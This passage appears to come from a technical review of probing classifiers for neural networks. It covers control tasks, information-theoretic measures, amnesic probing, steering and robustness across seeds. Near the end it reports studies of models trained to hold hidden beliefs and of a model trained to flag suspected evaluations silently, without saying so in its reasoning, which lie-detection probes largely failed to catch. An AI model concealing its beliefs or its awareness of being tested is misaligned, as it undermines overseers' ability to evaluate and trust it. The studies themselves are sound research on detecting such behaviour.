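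Their second method, variational coding, charges for the size of the probe directly:

total length = bits for the probe's weights + bits for the labels given those weights

The methods agreed closely. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, which comes before the two layers in the table, they gave the opposite result from accuracy. The probe got 93.7% of the real labels right and 96.3% of the random ones, probably because this layer represents a word identically in every sentence. That makes a fixed random label easy to look up, while a real label can change with context, as when "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send by online coding, compared with 173 for the real ones, because the probe must learn each word's random label separately.

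Description length also makes the choice of how much data to use matter less, because it adds up performance over training sets of increasing size. In a second set of experiments, which used all the data, probes scored 97.8% on the first layer of trained ELMo and 95.7% on the same layer with random weights. The description lengths differed much more clearly, at 192 and 294 kilobits.

Description length was also more reliable than accuracy. With one random seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48% on ELMo's first layer and 97.31% on its second. With another seed, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which reversed the order. Description length ranked the first layer ahead with all five seeds. On the embedding layer, accuracy wrongly favoured the random labels in eight of ten probe designs, and description length did so in none.

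A length in bits still depends on the number of labels, the size of the blocks and the kind of probe. Researchers can use it to rank layers within one study, but comparing lengths from studies with different datasets is not very informative.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues had a deeper objection to probing than their complaint about memorisation. People often say that probes measure how much information a layer encodes about a property. The standard definition of that amount is mutual information:

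I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property and R is the representation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for someone who has R and unlimited ability to analyse it.

The network computes R from a sentence S, and computation cannot add information about T that S did not already contain. This is the data-processing inequality, I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If the network also never produces the same activations for two different sentences, someone could in principle work back from R to S, so no information is lost either. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since activations can take vastly more values than there are sentences. It follows that

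I(T; R) = I(T; S)

If a layer's activations differ for every sentence, they contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, whether or not the network has been trained. When a trained and an untrained network both meet this condition, the amount of information can't distinguish them, so any difference in probe accuracy between them must reflect something else.

The argument also contradicts the advice to use simple probes. A probe's average −log₂p is never lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The better the probe predicts T, the closer this bound is to the true value, so the most accurate probe available gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

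Pimentel and colleagues compared how much BERT and fastText, which gives each word a fixed embedding regardless of context, reduce uncertainty about part of speech in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 and fastText's embeddings to 0.39, so context contributed only 0.16 bits. In six of the languages BERT did no better than fastText, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits worse. In theory BERT can't do worse, because a probe could recover each word from BERT's activations and look up its fastText embedding. Real probes trained on limited data can't do this, so even these estimates partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

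### Information that a limited probe can use

Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a network might make information easier to extract and urged researchers to define this properly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a definition a few months earlier. It restricts the predictions to a chosen family V, such as all linear probes:

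usable information = (lowest average −log₂p in V without the activations) − (lowest average −log₂p in V with them)

If the family of predictors V includes every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

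A layer can do the same, as the square of activations from the earlier example shows: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If each corner is labeled by whether its two units have the same sign, the activations determine the label completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the linear probe with the lowest loss in bits gives both labels a probability of one half at every corner, so the usable information is 0. If the next layer has a unit equal to the product of these two, a linear probe can read the label from that unit alone. Usable information then rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information has not changed.

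This reply justifies probing only as a measure of how well one family of predictors can extract a property with a given amount of training data. Two researchers who choose different families can therefore reach different answers about the same layer without either making a mistake. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information also depends on direction, since one variable can be easy to predict from another even when the reverse is hard.

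Usable information can also come from simple sources, such as the identity of the word. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore measured how much usable information a layer gives a probe beyond the fixed word embeddings. With this measure, parts of speech and other properties were accessible at deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested.

### Nonsense words as a test of syntax probes

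A probe may also rely on a property other than the one it is named after. Syntax probes are designed to recover the tree of grammatical links between the words of a sentence. In ordinary text, the meanings of words help predict these links, because "dog" and "barks" are likely to be linked whatever the sentence's structure.

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two kinds of syntax probe on ordinary sentences, then tested them on similar sentences with invented words in place of many real ones. The invented words had suitable endings, so the sentences kept their grammar but lost much of their meaning. A probe that extracts only syntax should do equally well on both kinds of sentence.

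Both probes did worse with all three language models. The share of links that one probe got right fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though with BERT it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline with no access to context. The other probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words. Its lead over a baseline that ignores the words altogether shrank by 53% with BERT and by 77% with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. With GPT-2, it did slightly worse than simply linking each word to the next (0.580 against 0.584).

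The probes' scores on ordinary text therefore reflected meaning as well as syntax, a failure of discriminant validity. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lacked syntax, because the probes' training data contained no invented words. Probes trained on nonsense might have extracted syntactic information that these missed, but the study had too few invented words to test this.

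### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Word identity and meaning are both ways for the input to give a property away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general way to allow for them. The researcher first names some simple inputs and measures how well they alone predict the property. This is the floor. The ceiling is how well the full input can predict it, and the gap between the two is the headroom. The normalised score is

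share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Pimentel and colleagues point out that a representation can't contain more information than its input. The input therefore limits how well a probe can score, so a low score may be close to the best possible.

Garg applied this to scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The probe predicted a quantity that depends both on how much a gene's activity really varies between cells and on how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell. Sequencing depth, the simple input, gave an R² of 0.60 on its own in one dataset and 0.13 in another. The probe scored 0.81 in the first and 0.57 in the second but recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%. The same raw score would have meant very different things in the two datasets, since a probe scoring 0.60 would have recovered none of the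 headroom in the first and about 56% in the second.

Headroom can also change with the data. Garg trained small Transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ. Garg then tested the networks on data where random error within each study hid most of those differences.

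| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe score | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 82% |

The network recovered a slightly larger share of the information available, so the drop from 0.64 to 0.40 does not show that its representation of the probed quantity got worse. Its final answers did get worse, with their error rising from within 3% of an ideal method's to more than twice as large. Something other than the probed quantity must have suffered, but the normalised probe score does not show what.

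Garg also calculated floors for four well-known sets of probes on language models and a game-playing network, with mixed results:

- **Places:** a model's activations predict the coordinates of places from their names. Fragments of the names' spelling already give an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, but the probes recover 63–77% of the remaining headroom. For places within New York City, the scores of 0.22 and 0.36 are no better than the spelling floor of 0.33, allowing for its margin of error.
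- **Othello:** a network trained on lists of moves seems to track the board. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares is 74% accurate, worse than the 80% from noting who placed each disc and ignoring later flips. If the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, a linear probe reaches 99%, against a floor of 81%.
- **Truth:** for statements about which of two numbers is larger, the wording alone predicts truth with 97–99% accuracy. When both methods are trained on such statements and tested on translations, the wording is useless (49%) but the probe is 97% accurate.
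- **Users:** probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and economic status are 94–98% accurate, while word patterns in the conversations reach 92–98%.

When the controls also score high, a probe's accuracy can't be used to determine whether the network has the property. Garg notes, for example, that the simulated conversations with users were written to reveal the attributes, so almost any method would have done well on them.

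The normalised score is accurate only if its floor and ceiling are. If the simple inputs leave out an obvious clue, the floor is too low and the network gets credit for the clue. If the ceiling is too low, the share recovered is too high. For the language models, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which can only understate the share. A layer can also score below the floor despite having useful information, if it discards the simple inputs while adding something new. The linear Othello probe's negative score therefore does not prove that the layer has no information about flips. Garg recommends choosing the simple inputs before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several floors when there is no obvious choice.

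### Fragility when accuracy stops changing

Accuracy also can't register further change when it is close to its maximum. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes to tell sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" at 37 points early in the training of a small language model, OLMo-2 1B. Average accuracy reached about 95% by training step 4,000 and stayed there until step 36,000, the last one tested. A classifier that used only word counts reached 86% on these sentences, so much of the probes' accuracy may have come from individual words.

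Reblitz-Richardson's alternative is to add random noise to the activations and find the critical noise, the smallest amount that pushes a trained probe below 60% accuracy. A representation with a low critical noise is fragile. Suppose that the two kinds of sentence lie 1 unit on either side of the probe's boundary in one layer and 3 units in another. Accuracy is 100% in both layers without noise, but it falls below 60% once the noise has a standard deviation of about 4 in the first layer and 12 in the second.

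The second layer in the example might be an exact copy of the first with every activation tripled. It would then tolerate more noise without separating the sentences any better. Reblitz-Richardson found that activation size largely explained the differences in noise tolerance in OLMo. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 while accuracy stayed flat, which seemed to show a change that accuracy had missed. After adjusting for the overall size of the activations in each layer, the figures were 13.8 and 15.0. Late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones before the adjustment, and about twice as much after it.

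One result remained after the adjustment, but it was weaker. Reblitz-Richardson further trained three copies of the model, one on moral tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on a text by Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74–75% for all three. The copy trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, with an adjusted critical noise of 1.37 compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The adjustment removed about two-thirds of the original gap, and the remaining difference between the repeated statements and the tales was barely distinguishable from zero (0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91). Fragility may still be useful for comparing representations that have equal probe accuracy, but the evidence is thin and comes from one small model.

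### What the controls leave open

The controls don't always agree, because they treat word identity differently. For parts of speech, accuracy is slightly higher on ELMo's first layer, selectivity is higher on the second, and description length is shorter on the first (96 kilobits against 115). A layer that makes words easy to recognise gets a shorter description, because knowing the word helps to predict its part of speech, but it loses selectivity for the same reason. Which layer represents parts of speech better depends on whether recognising the word counts as part of the property, which no control can determine.

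Each control also tests only for shortcuts that researchers thought of. Random labels for words would not have exposed the position shortcut in written-out reasoning, and a test for position would not have exposed the location clues in New York place names. Controls are most convincing in artificial tasks, where researchers know every regularity in the data. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), small networks kept track of whether a running count was odd or even. Probes for the count were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences stayed at 50%, so memorisation did not account for the probes' accuracy.

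Even a result that clean does not show that the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still treats what can be concluded from the presence of information as a question that needs care. Answering it requires changing the activations and observing what happens to the output.

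## Interventions and transfer tests of probes

Suppose a linear probe accurately predicts from a layer's activations whether new sentences are in the past tense. This supports the conclusion that a linear predictor can decode tense from the layer, but it does not establish that the network uses tense to produce its output, or that the probe tracks tense itself rather than something that often comes with it, such as the word "yesterday".

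A probe's accuracy on new sentences, compared with suitable controls, is evidence that tense is decodable from the network's activations. Researchers intervene on the activations to find out whether the network uses tense. They also test what the probe tracks by giving it sentences whose tense doesn't match the words that usually accompany it, such as "Yesterday's paper is on the table", which is in the present tense but contains "yesterday".

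Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a formal version of the difference between decoding and use. They split a network into an early part that turns the input into activations z and a later part that turns z into the output. For a property m,

the layer contains m if m = g(z) for some simple function g, such as a linear probe

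the network uses m if output = k(m) for some function k

In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner's movements depend only on where it is in a simplified floor plan. Few networks depend so completely on a single property, so most intervention studies accept weaker evidence that a network uses a property, namely that changing the property in the activations changes the output.

### Properties a network did not need

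*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task, which was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One set of networks was trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help these networks choose an answer. The comparison networks were trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

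Probes did about equally well on networks that had no use for a property and on the comparison networks. For one design, they identified tense with 82.8% accuracy in the first group and 82.9% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 78.8% and 79.5% accuracy. The probes can't have done this by memorising words, because the words that revealed the property in their training sentences did not appear in the test sentences.

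Much of the information came from the networks' initial word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When networks of the same design started from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But the networks whose task did not require tense still encoded it about as well as the others.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The c did not affect the answer, yet probes could detect it well above chance. Probe accuracy was lower in networks with smaller layers, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have the capacity. These experiments show that decoding a property from a network is not enough to establish that the network uses it, but they do not show whether the networks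 trained on ordinary pairs used tense.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed use more directly by deleting a property and measuring the damage. They first train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech. Then they remove the probe's directions from every activation. For a single direction w of length 1, the new activations are

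h′ = h − (w · h)w

The probe can no longer predict the property from h′, but a new probe may be able to, using other directions. They therefore train another probe on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until the latest probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure how well it performs its original task.

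Removing any directions might harm a network, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time. This score was high because its input included that word.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
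|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

For parts of speech and named entities, the causal and decoding evidence agree. Probes can read these properties, and removing them does much more harm than removing random directions. The evidence disagrees for phrase boundaries, which probes read well but which could be removed without harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted nearly all of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much harm.

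As a further control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the procedure had removed more than the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the network and trained its final step to use them. For the 12 parts of speech, word accuracy recovered to 97.3%, above the original level because of the extra training. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

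Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not predict how much a property matters to the network. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss of word accuracy after removal was only about 0.09 in absolute value. However, this figure depends heavily on how both are measured. The correlation is 0.77 if the properties are ranked by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label, and about 0.5 if the loss is also measured relative to random removal. Six properties are too few to choose between these figures, especially as the procedure removed more directions for properties with more labels. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for their conclusion, because a probe could clearly decode them but removing them had no effect.

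### Removing the wrong feature

Amnesic probing assumes that the probe's directions encode only the property being studied. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) challenge this assumption in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They found that a probe still gave some weight to other features even when conditions were as favourable as possible for it to learn only the intended concept.

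For example, suppose a network has two units. Unit 1 is 1 for past tense and −1 for present tense, while unit 2 is 1 if the sentence comes from a story and −1 otherwise. The network's output depends only on unit 2. Because the two units have the same value for 90% of sentences, a tense probe might learn the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Removing that direction changes the activations for a past-tense sentence from a story from (1, 1) to (−0.12, 0.16), which erases most of unit 2's activation as well as most of unit 1's.

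The remaining direction still predicts tense 90% of the time, so the procedure runs again and deletes it. The network can no longer distinguish stories from other texts, and its performance collapses. A researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using tense. Removing random directions would not reveal the mistake if the layer had many other units, because random directions would rarely overlap much with unit 2. Giving the tense labels back would restore up to 90% of the network's answers, since tense and story agree that often, which might seem to confirm the wrong conclusion.

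### Steering along a probe's direction

An alternative to removing a property is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations and observe whether the output changes accordingly. If pushing a language model along its "positive sentiment" direction produces more positive text, the direction has a causal effect. A probe's direction is not necessarily the best one for steering, even if it is the best one for predicting the property.

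Suppose unit 1 carries the property plus some noise, and unit 2 carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels the noise. Steering along that direction would lower unit 2 as much as it raised unit 1, even though unit 2 does not carry the property. The difference between the average activations with and without the property involves only unit 1, so steering along it would leave unit 2 unchanged, but using it as a probe would not cancel the noise.

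Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this trade-off in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They calculated a range of directions from the formula

direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

and scaled each to the same length. Δμ is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same kind, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects heavily for that variation, as a good probe does, while a very large λ leaves just Δμ. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each push until all of them disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences equally.

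In all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was, for both truthfulness and sentiment. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probes had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for Δμ. But for truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had only 21–64% of Δμ's effect on the models' preference for true answers over false ones.

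The size of the gap in steering effect between probe directions and Δμ was less stable, partly because probe directions depend on the prompt. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ when the probe used whole reviews and steering used shortened ones. When both used the same text, the direction near the best probe had 22–54% of Δμ's effect. For truthfulness in one model, Gemma, using the same text for both made that direction steer better than Δμ, though a direction between the two steered better still.

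### A state that could be decoded but not steered

If probe directions are often poor for steering, failing to steer with one is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property. This affects a result in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to detect six states, including the model's level of effort and its estimate of the audience's expertise. For audience expertise, one prompt asked for an explanation suited to a PhD researcher and another for one suited to a five-year-old. Probes told these apart with 83% accuracy in a 14-billion-parameter model and 99% in a 30-billion-parameter one.

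Steering the larger model towards low effort cut its answers from 680 words to 491, so the decoding and causal evidence agree for effort. Steering along the audience direction changed a score for technical language the wrong way, and by only 0.05 and 0.04 in the two models. Li, Bai and colleagues call such a state "read-only", meaning that the model encodes it but later layers do not use it.

The models clearly used information about the audience. Changing the audience in the prompt moved the same score by 2.00 and 1.82, because the models wrote jargon for the researcher and simple analogies for the child. The steering test may have missed this because it used only 16 maths problems per condition in these models, and maths problems leave little room for technical vocabulary. Another possible reason is that the steering vector had a fixed length of 1, however large the model's activations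 were. In a model with 235 billion parameters, steering changed the audience score by 0.50, which conflicts with the general claim that the state can't be steered.

High probe accuracy is also limited evidence here that the model represents the audience's expertise, because the two prompts contained different words. A probe could do well just by detecting traces of "PhD" and "5-year-old". The safest conclusion is that this direction, at this strength, did not control the behaviour.

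### What an effect or its absence can show

Positive results from interventions are also limited evidence, because a strong push can produce combinations of activations that no real input would cause. Later layers were not trained on such combinations, so their response may reflect the disruption more than how the network normally works. Sadeghi and Becker reduce this problem with matched pushes, but they point out that equal disruption on neutral sentences does not guarantee equal disruption on the task.

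In another experiment, they steered models towards "unknown" while the models answered general-knowledge questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently when asked repeatedly, the share that turned into refusals rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Most of the effect was specific to the direction, but some of it occurred because the answers were easy to change. Without the random comparison, the whole effect could have been mistaken for evidence about the concept.

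If an intervention has no effect, the network may still be able to get the same information another way. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The method removes only information that a linear predictor can find, so later layers can reconstruct the property from what remains encoded nonlinearly.

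An intervention may also have no effect because the network has already used the information at an earlier layer. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer didn't lower accuracy, but removing it from the middle layers did when BERT had to predict hidden words. BERT may therefore use this information before the last layer. A null result at one layer doesn't rule out that the network uses the property at another.

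### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

Interventions provide little evidence about whether a probe tracks the property it is named after. Testing that requires inputs where the likely shortcuts no longer work, such as the nonsense words used to test syntax probes. For probes meant to detect truth, negation is a demanding test. A probe trained on "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" could succeed by detecting the association between "Paris", "capital" and "France". "Paris is not the capital of France" keeps that association but is false, so a probe that relies on it would misclassify the sentence.

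Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that truth probes failed on negated sentences. Other researchers have since disagreed about whether language models have a stable truth direction. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) note that Marks and Tegmark, and Bürger and colleagues, found directions that passed causal tests, while Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred only between tasks requiring similar skills. Mishra and colleagues argue that the disagreement is hard to resolve because most transfer tests change style, topic and dataset at once.

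Mishra and colleagues varied writing style, medical specialty and question collection one at a time. They trained probes in four language models to tell correct answers to medical exam questions from incorrect ones, using textbook-style prose. When they tested the probes on the same kind of questions rewritten in the style of a patient, a clinical note or an informal online post, AUC fell by 0.095 on average. It fell by about 0.03 on medical specialties absent from training, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions. They also rewrote questions from the second collection in the format of the training questions and found that the difference in format did not explain the drop.

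The probes therefore seem to have learned something that mostly carries over to reworded text but depends partly on the dataset. The comparison slightly favours the rewording results, because the researchers picked the best layer for each style but used one fixed layer for the other datasets.

It is also unclear whether the probes detect truth or the models' judgment of it. Each prompt included a question about whether the answer was correct, and the probe used the activations from just before the model replied. The probability the model gave to "Yes" predicted correctness about as well as the probe did, so a probe that detected only that the model was about to say "Yes" would produce the same result.

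von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from a model's apparent point of view. They had three language models answer as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Comparing within one character matters because a probe could otherwise score well by detecting the conspiracy theorist.

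### Language proficiency across collections of essays

The drop was larger for probes that predict how well someone writes in a foreign language. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) used 6,049 essays by learners of seven languages, taken from nine collections and graded on the European scale from beginner to advanced. They scored the probes by weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with the graders that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

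The probes averaged 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same mix of collections, and 0.379 when the test essays came from a collection left out of training. They outperformed a predictor that used only essay, sentence and word length by 0.141 in the first case but only 0.043 in the second. Most of the probes' advantage over length measures was therefore specific to the collections they were trained on.

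Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the probes had learned features such as topic, language and type of task, which correlate with particular grades within a collection. Another possible explanation is that the same grade means slightly different things in different collections, since some took grades from several raters and another took them from the course the learner was attending. The simple predictor also did worse on new collections. A transfer failure can come from inconsistent labels, which better probes would not fix, as well as from a probe that tracks the wrong thing.

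### Models with a planted state

Researchers can also test probes on models trained to have a known state. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which it verified from the models' written reasoning. Probes that had worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on these models. A second language model that read the written reasoning still reached 0.82 accuracy, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

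Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, planted a state that varies from prompt to prompt. They trained a 27-billion-parameter language model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified the prompt as a test, and to avoid mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tested whether ten linear probes could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They built all ten from the original model, without using the sign as a label.

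None of the probes reliably predicted the sign. The best had a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, which slightly overstates its performance because it is the highest of ten. Its AUC was 0.79 and 0.85 on two sets but about chance on the other two. On the set where it scored 0.85, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

The section sign is an imperfect label. Telling the model that the prompt was not an evaluation cut the sign's frequency to below 1%, but without such a statement the sign mainly tracked exam-like questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of exam questions and only 5% of answers to one set of harmful requests, even though the original model sometimes remarked that such requests might be tests. A probe that detected suspicion about a request's purpose would therefore have scored badly against this label. The further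 training may also have changed how the model represents tests. No probe was trained on the sign itself, so the result shows that existing probes failed to transfer but does not show that the activations lacked the information.

One of the ten directions steered the model but failed as a probe, the opposite of the audience direction. On a set of ordinary user conversations, steering along it raised the frequency of the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering against it lowered the frequency to 0.9%. As a probe on the same set, the direction had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. It also steered the model but failed as a probe on two other sets.

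This direction was a difference between averages, the kind that Sadeghi and Becker found better for steering than for probing. Steering and probing also have different criteria for success. Steering succeeds if it makes the sign more common overall, whereas a probe has to identify which prompts the model takes for tests. A direction can therefore have a causal effect on a behaviour and still be useless for detecting when that behaviour will occur.

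## Consistency across training seeds and datasets

A researcher who finds that a probe recovers tense from a layer with 84% accuracy can repeat the measurement in three ways. The first, which takes the least compute, is to test the same network and probe on new sentences. The second is to retrain the probe on the same activations with a new seed. The third, which takes the most compute, is to retrain the network and fit a new probe to it.

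The meaning of a change in a probe's score depends on what was varied. If the network and probe stay the same and only the test sentences change, the difference is sampling error. If retraining only the probe changes the score, the score depends partly on the probe's initial weights. If retraining the network changes the score, the networks may differ, but the spread also includes the probe's instability, since each network gets its own probe. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across retrained networks and 2 points across probes retrained on one network. If the two sources of variation are independent, differences between the networks account for a standard deviation of √(3² − 2²), or about 2.2 points.

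Retraining does not expose errors that all the runs share, such as an unrepresentative set of test inputs. For example, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) uses RSA to compare image networks with human brain scans, with five seeds for each training method. In the inferior temporal cortex, all five networks trained by the standard method scored higher than every untrained one (at least 0.0087, against at most 0.0073). But the uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger than the spread between seeds. The interval for the difference ran from 0.014 in favour of the trained networks to 0.004 in favour of the untrained ones, so the agreement across seeds does not settle which kind scores higher.

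### Retraining the measuring tool

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, retrained probes with three seeds on each of seven language models. They used two types of test sentence, such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary should leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John should. The probe had to pick the right person from the activations, so guessing would be right half the time. There were only 48 sentences, in English, Chinese and German, and each probe trained on 47 and predicted the one left out. The table shows how many of the 48 sentences the probes got right with each seed.

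| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 45 | 45 | 43 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 40 | 39 | 43 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 48 | 47 | 47 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 39 | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 29 | 23 | 30 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 31 | 29 | 35 | 5.2 |

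The best and worst seeds differ by one sentence for Qwen3-14B and by seven for Gemma-4 E4B Base, whose worst seed is slightly below chance. These probes have far more weights than training sentences, so many different weight settings can fit them equally well, and the seed influences which one the probe ends up with. Depending on the seed, a researcher who used only one could have concluded that Gemma's activations contain some usable information about the answer or none.

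The accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B Instruct would typically change by about 7 percentage points with a new set of 48 independent sentences, so its zero doesn't mean that its score is precise.

Sparse autoencoders, also trained on a fixed network's activations, depend heavily on the seed. They represent each set of activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two autoencoders differing only in seed shared 30% of their features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a layer of the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. An older autoencoder design gave more consistent features than the newer one used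 for these figures. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features, which recur across seeds, carry most of the signal needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually, but they reflect small groups of dimensions that also recur across seeds and that each autoencoder splits into features differently. A feature's absence from one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

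### Retraining image networks

The 44% agreement between the final layers of All-CNN-C is at the low end of what Mehrer and colleagues found. Copies of a second design, All-CNN-7, shared at least 71% of the variance in their distances. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, agreement fell to 62% in one of the later layers but rose again to 84% in the layer before the output. Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on separate sets of images from the same categories, and found that changing only the initial weights reduced agreement about as much as changing all the training images.

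Most of the disagreement concerned images within a category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the ten categories, the distances between these averages shared 88% of their variance across copies of All-CNN-C. Averaging alone does not explain the increase, because averages of randomly chosen groups of images agreed less. The copies had learned much the same relations between categories but arranged individual cats or ships differently. Training to classify images rewards a network for separating the categories but does little to constrain how it arranges the images within each one. These data give good support for the claim that networks of this design represent categories alike, but not for extending that claim to individual images.

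Agreement was highest after the first pass through the training data and fell as accuracy rose. Each network also came to resemble its own later versions more than it resembled the other networks, which would be unlikely if the differences were just measurement noise. However, the measure does contribute to the differences. The correlation distance used to calculate the 44% figure can change when a representation rotates, even if the rotation doesn't affect classification, and subtracting each unit's average activation raised agreement slightly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised it to 65% at best.

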